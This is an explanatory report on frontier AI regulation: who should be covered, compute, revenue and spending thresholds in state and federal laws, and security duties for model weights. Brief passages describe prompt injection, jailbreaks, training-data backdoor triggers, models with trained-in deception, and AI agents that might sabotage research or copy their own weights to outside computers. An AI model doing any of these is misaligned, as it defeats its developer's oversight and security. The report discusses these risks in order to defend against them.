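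### Dangers that do not belong to one model

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples of risks that rules about individual models would miss:

- **A stolen method.** A developer discovers a powerful new algorithm and guards it badly. A foreign adversary steals it and trains powerful models of its own, without ever taking a copy of the developer's models.
- **An unvetted employee.** A developer fails to check a new hire properly, and the new hire sabotages the systems it relies on for safety.
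- **An abolished safeguard.** A developer secretly closes an internal governance body that was supposed to catch such failures.
- **Two models together.** One model is a highly capable autonomous agent with no access to dangerous non-public data on biological threats. Another is much weaker but has some of that data. The combination could be far more dangerous than either model alone.

The theft of a training method illustrates the case for regulating developers well. European law requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission treats theft of the weights as a serious incident, but a training method is neither a model nor physical infrastructure. Legislators could regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a description precise enough to be useful might give secrets away. Requiring the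 company to protect its research avoids this problem.

The example of the two models gives less support to the case for regulating developers instead of models. The danger comes from the models' properties, even though neither model has all of them. To see the problem, a developer would need to know that one model is a skilled agent and the other has the dangerous data, which would probably take evaluations. The example is a good reason to examine a company's models together, but they would still need to be examined.

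All four examples are about what duties the law imposes. None requires the law to select developers by company characteristics, since a law triggered by a single large model could still impose company-wide duties.

### Banks, drugs and safety after release

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies because a bank can make a safe product dangerous by how it behaves later, which a drug company can seldom do. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, whereas frontier AI development changes quickly.

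A widely used AI system resembles a bank's continuing services in some ways, because its developer has to keep watching for attacks after release. Users keep devising new jailbreaks. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing private information, a technique called prompt injection. Someone may also have planted text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when a particular signal appears in its input. Approving the model on the day of release doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep watching for these attacks.

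If a model doesn't follow its developer's intentions, its faults could also spread through the company, because the developer might use it to train other models, update existing ones or monitor the company's computer security. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

The word "often" matters because they rely on the opposite point elsewhere. They reject rules aimed only at AI users, arguing that dangerous properties such as deception will have been "baked into the model during training", where users can do little about them. A company with excellent procedures could still produce such a model. They cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, but also Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*, and say that their argument survives if O'Keefe is right.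 The argument for supervising companies does survive, but if O'Keefe is right, supervision alone gives less assurance that their models are safe.

The banking analogy fits poorly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Other people can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall it or make them install a correction. The drug comparison fits this kind of release better, because the last good opportunity to prevent harm comes before publication.

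Continuing supervision can also be model-based. The Commission's guidelines require the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the model's risks continuously, from the start of the large pretraining run to the end of the model's use. The comparison with banks is therefore a better argument against one-time approval than against model-based regulation.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

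Developers often make new products by changing or combining old models, so a law that requires a report on every "new model" must define which changes make a model new. Ball suggested in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the idea of a single, finished model could become outdated if developers learn to update weights continually during use.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its chatbot every month, connects it to a web browser in March, and in April gives it ten times longer to work on each question. If the law treated every change as a new model, the developer would have to file reports constantly. If it counted only new pretraining runs, it might not cover the April change, which could add more capability than all the fine-tuning.

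Ball and Ramakrishnan would require the company to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous propensities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The April change might require such a disclosure, whether the company called it a new model, a new setting or a new product.

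The other example is model specs, documents describing how a model should behave in important situations. The law could require that an up-to-date public spec cover every model the company offers to the public. A developer that wanted all its chatbots to behave alike could publish one spec, as some already do. If it also sold a version for hospitals that should behave differently, it could write a second. The regulator would not need to decide how many models the company has.

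The solution works very well for specs, because an official can check that the documents exist and are current, though this doesn't show that the models behave as described. It works less well for disclosures, because somebody still has to judge which capability gains are "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that detecting and measuring new capabilities will remain hard under any regime. The solution largely achieves their narrower aim of removing an artificial argument about definitions.

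The Commission avoids the argument differently, by treating everything a developer does to a model after the start of one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. All the changes in the chatbot example would therefore fall under one set of continuing duties. This rule is clear, but it depends on having an identifiable pretraining run as its starting point. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training could make it unclear what counts as a separate run, in which case the Commission would need another starting point.

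### After the pretraining era

Caputo (2025) explains why pretraining suited regulators well. A company that wanted a much better model needed a great deal of hardware, which officials could track. Officials could also use scaling laws to predict roughly what the next model would be able to do and prepare for its risks. They could focus on a few large companies that could bear the cost of regulation.

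If progress depends less on the scale of pretraining, officials lose some of this warning. Many more developers might also reach the frontier. That would make entity-based rules harder to run too, because they are easiest to run when a few large companies do the dangerous work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. Caputo also considers that scale could become decisive again, which is a reason to keep measuring compute even if compute alone no longer decides much. Caputo discusses options including more transparency, counting all compute and building regulators' own expertise.

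Evidence as of 2026 mostly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that compute is becoming a worse proxy. Fixed thresholds are also likely to catch too many models. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But distillation and longer reasoning allow capable models to stay below it.

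Lawmakers have adopted only part of this advice. California, New York and Illinois still define a frontier model by training compute, although California reserves its strictest rules for developers with high revenue. New York's original law also covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. California's use of both compute and revenue works fairly well as the number of large models grows, since a small developer that passes 10^26 FLOP avoids the strictest rules. It works less well for small, capable models where a duty applies only to models above the compute threshold.

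### The distance from company rules to a licence

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from public disclosures to independent audits to licensing and inspection like that of nuclear power plants. They do not argue for licensing or any other particular duty, though they consider meaningful transparency requirements of some kind prudent. They call their ideas exploratory and say they may disagree with each other about the details. They also think a hybrid law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

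A licence doesn't need an entity-based trigger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from compute thresholds and proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. Access to the newest AI chips could depend on joining the scheme.

An advocate of licensing who relies on Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument must also show that disclosure duties and fines would be too weak, and that an authority could tell which developers are fit to operate. The perverse incentives that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would also be stronger under licensing, because a developer that could lose its permission to operate has much more reason to avoid discovering a dangerous capability than one that risks only extra paperwork.

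## Which companies are covered: spending, revenue and compute thresholds

Any regime for frontier developers, from simple disclosure to a licence, needs a test for which companies it covers. By December 2026 three states had enacted one, a bill in the House of Representatives contained a more elaborate one, and Anthropic had published a proposal. Nearly all of these tests combine training compute with a financial measure, such as spending or revenue. They differ in how much compute they require, which financial measure they use and over what period, so a company can be covered by one test but not another.

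### The laws and proposals

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

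New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor that would require state-licensed audits and could limit developers' computing resources.

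Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, and it remains a bill. If enacted, it would largely displace the state laws by barring states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this ban is aimed at.

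Anthropic (2026) published its framework in June as advice to governments, mainly the US federal government. The company has an interest in the outcome because the framework's test would cover it and its main competitors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted the only test here that does not use compute. They offer their wording as an illustration and say that a legislature could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions.

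| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan** | No condition | Over $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last calendar year, or planned for this one | Academic proposal |
| **SB 53 (California)** | Over 10^26 FLOP | For the strictest duties, over $500 million revenue last calendar year, with affiliates | In force |
| **RAISE Act (New York)** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
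| **SB 315 (Illinois)** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| **Anthropic** | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Company proposal |
| **FRONTIER Act: frontier developer** | Over 10^26 FLOP | No condition | House bill |
| **FRONTIER Act: large** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months, with affiliates | House bill |
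| **FRONTIER Act: very large** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months, with affiliates | House bill |

### What the figures count

Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue from all sources, not just AI, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under the same control.

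The FRONTIER Act's figures are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look. Spending of $1 billion over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of the annual amount in the other two spending tests. Revenue of $50 million averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' figure. A developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, $100 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in yearly AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under state law. With $600 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending, it would be large only under state law.

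"AI spending" also has two meanings. The FRONTIER Act counts money for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating any kind of AI, however the company's accountants classify the spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with reasoning at roughly human level or better. An auditor applying their test would have to divide a research budget between general-purpose models and narrower systems, such as software for driving cars.

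Anthropic's revenue condition raises a similar problem. A search engine might earn most of its money from advertisements placed beside AI-written answers, and its owner could dispute how much of that money is AI revenue. The dispute would seldom affect whether the company is covered, though, because such a company would probably meet the spending condition anyway.

The tests also take effect at different times. Suppose a developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP starts selling access in February 2027 and earns $600 million by December. Under state law, it becomes large only on 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds apply on the first day of every month, so the same developer would become large soon after its revenue passed $50 million, provided it had spent enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test could apply before the developer had trained anything, because it includes planned spending.

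### Four invented companies

Suppose that four companies have had the following yearly figures for the last three years, with affiliates included:

- **The large laboratory** earns $10 billion from AI, spends $8 billion developing it and has trained several models above 10^26 FLOP.
- **The start-up** earns $5 million, spends $1.2 billion on general-purpose AI and has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP.
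- **The distiller** earns $2 billion by selling a small model that it trained on a larger model's outputs. It used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and spends $200 million on research.
- **The technology group** earns $100 billion, mostly from other products. It spends $4 billion on AI, including $1.5 billion on general-purpose research, but its largest model used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Three state laws | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
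|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large laboratory** | Covered | Covered as large | Covered | Covered as very large |
| **Start-up** | Covered | Covered, lighter duties | Covered | Covered, lowest tier |
| **Distiller** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Technology group** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All the tests cover the large laboratory, so a legislature that cared only about today's biggest developers could choose almost any of them.

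The start-up shows a serious weakness in the revenue conditions. Its three-year spending of $3.6 billion is more than three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer, but its three-year revenue is only $15 million, so neither the state laws nor the federal bill would require it to publish a safety framework. If it kept its model for its own use, it would not have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins when a developer gives outsiders access.

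The start-up would also avoid the fines that accompany these duties in California and New York. It must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, impose civil penalties for reporting failures only on *large* frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to every frontier developer.

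California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That aim is sensible, but a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on frontier AI isn't behind the frontier and can afford a compliance department. Anthropic's test handles this case better because it covers companies with either high revenue or high spending.

Anthropic's test covers the distiller only because of the lower compute threshold. If the distiller had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, no test would have covered it, despite its $2 billion in revenue. The state laws count the compute used for later modifications to an existing model, but a distilled model is normally a new one, so the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards it. Whether leaving the distiller out is a mistake depends on what its model can do, which none of these figures measures.

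Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers the technology group. The test may be too broad here, since the group might have no dangerous model. It may also give useful early warning if the group has been hiring researchers and running experiments before its first very large training run. Once that run began, the group's revenue would make it a large developer in all three states. It would also immediately enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier, because its $12 billion of AI spending over three years would count even though most of it went on narrower systems.

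Officials could reach all sixteen results from accounts and hardware records, without evaluating a model.

### Splitting a company to stay below a threshold

A developer with a $2.7 billion research budget could try to escape Ball and Ramakrishnan's test by dividing the work among three companies that spend $900 million each. They anticipate this and list several legal doctrines that courts and regulators already use against similar manoeuvres:

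- **Veil piercing:** a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually because the owners have abused it.
- **Substantive consolidation:** a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.
- **The integrated enterprise test:** in labour law, several businesses count as one employer if they are closely connected, for example through shared management and ownership.
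- **Common control tests:** a banking regulator looks at whether one owner controls several firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That seems right when a developer crudely splits itself into three companies. But courts apply veil piercing and substantive consolidation based on the facts of each case, often after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator needs to know in advance who must comply. An affiliate rule is more useful here because it requires affiliated companies to add their figures together from the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no such rule, and a legislature that used it should add one.

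The state laws' affiliate rules combine companies' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company continues with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model. But in California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company meets that test. New York deals with this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert", and the engrossed text of the Illinois act has the same definition. California's SB 53 has no such provision, although a court there might still treat an obvious sham as a single developer.

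The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule appears to have a drafting mistake. State law covers control exercised "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since Rep. Trahan's office describes the thresholds as including affiliates and mentions no such exception. Using the states' wording would fix the problem.

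Minority investors are harder to deal with, because a cloud company might own 30% of a developer and supply all its computing without clearly controlling it. SB 53 does not define control. US bank holding company law treats 25% of a class of voting shares as control, and the Federal Reserve can find that an investor with a smaller stake has a controlling influence. A law on frontier developers could use a similar rule. It would also need to specify how to value computing that an investor supplies free or at a discount, since the FRONTIER Act counts only amounts "paid or incurred".

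### Who can change the numbers

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of this power among the changes that legislators made to address opposition. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Only the Legislature can now change the thresholds, but the Department of Technology will advise it each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The Department must consider whether developers can determine before they begin training if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

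New York has a similar arrangement. The office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and will recommend updates each year from 2028, but the amended act gives the office no express power to change the thresholds.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider raising them at least every two years.

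This restriction conflicts with the bill's instruction to the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower the compute threshold. If building a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 but only 10^25 in 2028, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to match.

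The restriction still has some merit, because it prevents an agency from gradually extending its authority to small companies, and inflation alone will justify raising the revenue and spending thresholds over time. It makes much less sense for compute. A better rule would let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold but leave any reduction in the financial thresholds to Congress, so that small companies would remain in the lightest tier.

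Anthropic recommends a yearly review of its criteria by a government agency, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad discretion. It accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier and their spending change more slowly than their models do. That is plausible for the list of companies but less so for a fixed spending threshold, since more companies will pass $1 billion a year if the industry's spending keeps growing.

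Choosing a good threshold takes more knowledge than applying one, because nobody can say whether models trained with 10^25 FLOP are dangerous without studying some of them. Thresholds therefore don't remove the need for model evaluations, but they make it easier to meet. Researchers could test a sample of models every year or two, and a mistake about one model would not decide whether its developer could stay in business.

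### Companies that the thresholds miss

California's expert report of June 2025 warned that thresholds based on facts about the developer may miss key players. The Institute for Law & AI likewise preferred to base the definition on training compute. The concern is justified for revenue, because a start-up can train a frontier model before it has any customers. Spending is a better measure, since training still takes money. A spending threshold would still miss a company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, and a compute threshold probably would too if the method was cheaper because it needed less compute.

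Legislators could reduce these gaps by covering companies that meet any one of several conditions, but they have mostly required companies to meet all of them. To count as a large developer under state law, a company must pass both a compute test and a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test to those two. Each added condition exempts some dangerous companies along with the harmless ones.

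**Capabilities behind the frontier.** Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the possibility that many cheaper models become able to help someone make a biological weapon, in which case a regime for the largest developers would cover only a small part of the danger. They argue that this regime would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks, such as sophisticated deception during training. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier had the dangerous capability, a second company-based regime could cover them.

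That probably wouldn't work for long once the capability had spread widely. Governments might then consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, but they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to similar measures against biological and cyber attacks. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

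**Open weights.** Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53 because it lets others copy and modify the model. Giving a model away earns little money, so an independent developer funded by investors or donations could publish a very capable model and remain below every revenue threshold. Affiliate rules prevent this only for companies with large revenue from other businesses, such as Meta, whose advertising revenue counts even though its Llama models are free to download.

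People who modify a published model mostly fall outside the rules. If a small company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with 10^26 FLOP, the modified model is still a frontier model under California's SB 53, but the company isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't used that much compute itself. This is reasonable for the thousands of people who make harmless adjustments, but it also means that someone who removes a model's safeguards has no duties under the law.

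New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption probably makes little difference for now.

**Foreign developers.** Companies based abroad are not exempt from the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York.

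A state can enforce its rules by fining a foreign company that has American customers and bank accounts, but it has little power over one that publishes model weights from abroad and sells nothing in the United States. Officials would also struggle to check such a company's spending or hardware records.

The thresholds can exclude important foreign models. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model. R1's base model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold would also exclude it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test could cover DeepSeek, but only if officials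 could establish that the company spends over $1 billion a year.

These gaps limit what a licensing regime for large developers could achieve, but it would still have some value. If dangerous capabilities usually appear first at companies that spend billions, covering those companies gives a government time to prepare before the capabilities spread. How much time depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

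### Registration for the largest developers

The FRONTIER Act would require large companies to register. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and the people to contact. This is registration rather than licensing because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse the statement on the grounds that the developer is careless or its models are dangerous. The bill would license only the independent verification organisations that would assess the very large developers.

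A large developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That is a small sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. The developer would renew its statement every year, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

New York has already opened registration ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must renew their statements every two years, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The engrossed text of the Illinois act includes a similar filing duty from the same date.

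Registration demands little of developers, but it would make the thresholds easier to enforce. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, which helps officials identify affiliates and notice when a developer has split itself up. Registration is less helpful for finding a company that wrongly believes, or pretends, that it is below the thresholds. Officials would need to learn about that company from another source, such as its cloud provider, investors or employees.

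## Security obligations: model weights, research secrets and insiders

A law that covers a developer can require it to protect its most dangerous assets from theft and sabotage. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and no order to the developer can recover the copy. Of a developer's duties, security also seems to depend least on model evaluations, because an auditor can try to break into a company's network without knowing what its models can do.

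### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

Most AI security rules focus on model weights. Anthropic's framework also covers the computers that train and run models, the company's internal development processes, and the access it gives to trusted partners. Outside evaluators sometimes receive versions of a model with weakened safeguards, so they would need correspondingly strong security.

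Model weights are large files, so they take time to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, therefore recommends a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights.

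A speed limit does much less to protect algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models. A description of one might fit on a few pages, and the researchers who invented it will remember it when they change jobs. In a report, RAND, a US research institute, identifies 44 ways to attack these secrets. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because so many people and systems hold parts of them. It also finds, however, that many frontier developers may already be taking the more basic precautions.

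Attackers include criminals, foreign states and the developer's own staff. AI agents are a newer concern. A developer that lets agents write code and run experiments gives them much of the access its engineers have, and an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Thiergart and colleagues treat this risk as a form of insider threat. They say that defences against states also help against it, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, does include such measures, for example sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

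### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for describing a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
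| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Outsiders put the leading developers near the middle of this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, says their security is broadly equivalent to SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Neither estimate comes from an audit, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details needed to check them.

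Several groups think developers will need more than this. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for systems that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Thiergart and colleagues want developers at that stage to have SL5. Their task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to start years earlier, because a company can't quickly put up a new building or get a chip maker to redesign its hardware. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice doesn't reach SL5.

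*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a possible American law combine basic controls at about SL3 with more demanding goals at SL3 to SL4. The controls would be prescriptive, meaning that the regulator specifies what to install. The goals would describe a result, such as keeping sophisticated state hackers away from the weights, and the developer would choose the method.

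Prescriptive controls are easier to audit but go out of date. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. With such a model, a ten-person criminal gang may be able to mount an attack that once took a hundred people. A security goal defined by the attacker's budget will also need revision, since a million dollars will buy a more capable attack each year.

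### What an auditor can check

A duty to have "good security" is hard to enforce, but a regulator can divide it into parts that leave evidence:

- **Inventory:** The developer keeps a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights. An auditor can compare it with backups, storage bills and a scan of the network.
- **Access control:** Only authorised people and programs can reach the weights, and people must prove their identity in more than one way. The EU Code expects a review of this access at least every six months. An auditor can look for former employees whose accounts still work.
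- **Logging:** The network records each attempt to read or copy the weights, in a place where the people involved can't edit the record. An auditor can copy a dummy file and see whether anyone notices.
- **Staff vetting:** The developer checks people's backgrounds before giving them access. An auditor can match the dates of the checks against the dates of access.
- **Penetration testing:** Skilled testers try to break in, or act as a dishonest employee would, and report how far they got.
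- **Repairs:** Each weakness gets a responsible person and a deadline, perhaps 14 days for a serious one. An auditor can repeat the original attack afterwards.
- **Incident reporting:** The developer tells the authority about a theft or break-in within a fixed time. An auditor can search the logs for incidents that it didn't report.

These checks can be done without evaluating a model, but they require an independent auditor because companies tend to overrate their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues found two clear examples in their study of seven American security regimes. When the US health department began auditing medical organisations that had mostly assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patient records. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit of a sample found serious gaps, including missing multifactor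 authentication. Many of those contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win or keep contracts.

Penetration tests are very informative when the testers break in. If they reach the weights in a week, a criminal gang probably can too, however good the company's paperwork is. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because real attackers can put in far more work. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while ten criminals working for four months put in about 170 and a thousand state hackers working for two years put in about 100,000. Testers can make up some of the difference by starting with a staff account and a plan of the network, but a commercial team still can't show that a developer would withstand a determined state.

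Government hackers could give a better answer, and the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe includes government penetration tests. Anthropic would support trials of such tests as the field matures. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would instead have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures protecting model weights. At the highest security levels, auditors will also have to rely on the system's design. For instance, they can measure whether a cable carries only one megabit per second, even if they can't imitate every possible attacker.

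### Disclosing security and meeting a standard

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework and the EU Code all require developers to address security, but they differ in who decides how much security is enough.

| | What it protects | Who decides how much is enough | Deadline for reporting stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Unreleased weights | The developer | 15 days, but only if the theft causes death or injury |
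| **FRONTIER Act** | Non-public weights | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | 72 hours, injured people or not |
| **Anthropic** | The whole development environment | The developer, in proportion to the consequences of a theft | 15 days, injured people or not |
| **EU Code** | Models and their physical infrastructure | The developer, which must also achieve a list of objectives | Five days, injured people or not |

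SB 53 comes closest to a pure disclosure rule. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights and then to comply with its own description. This goes beyond disclosure because the description is enforceable, but the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promised little and did it would comply. The incident reporting rule is also narrow. If a foreign state copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

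The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, fixes the reporting problem by counting any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident. It could also lead to a security standard, because the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including their cybersecurity sections. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether those requirements could specify a level of protection or only require a more detailed document. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests the second reading. Congress could resolve this by stating that the Under Secretary may set the required level of security.

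Anthropic's framework describes the most complete duty of the four. A developer would have to maintain a security programme that is robust against outsiders and insiders, run regular penetration tests, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and its progress on repairs. But the framework sets no deadline for those repairs. It lists civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but none specifically for poor security. A developer could still face a penalty for lying about its security programme.

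The EU Code comes closest to an auditable standard. A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop. It must also carry out listed measures, such as encrypting stored weights and testing its staff's integrity, or achieve the same objectives another way. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Code does not require any particular RAND level, so a signatory that aimed only to stop criminals could argue that this was adequate for its models. The Commission would then have to decide whether it was.

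### Vetting staff: defence contractors and dangerous pathogens

Access controls do little against a dishonest person whose job requires access. Two long-standing American regimes therefore require people to be vetted before they get access, and a licence for frontier developers could borrow from either.

The first is the facility clearance, which a company needs before it can handle classified information for the government. A facility clearance covers the organisation, and its employees need personal clearances as well. The process works roughly as follows:

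1. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. A company can't simply apply because it would like one.
2. The company discloses its owners and its foreign investors, debts and income. If foreign interests could influence it, the government can demand protective measures, such as a board of US citizens to oversee the classified work.
3. The company signs a security agreement and names the officers responsible for security and insider threats. They and the most senior manager must obtain personal clearances.
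4. Each employee who needs classified information fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as debts, crimes and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, officials decide whether to clear the person, and the government continues to monitor those it has cleared.
5. Government inspectors review the company's security. As Mitch and colleagues note, the government can terminate the clearance, after which the company can't do classified work.

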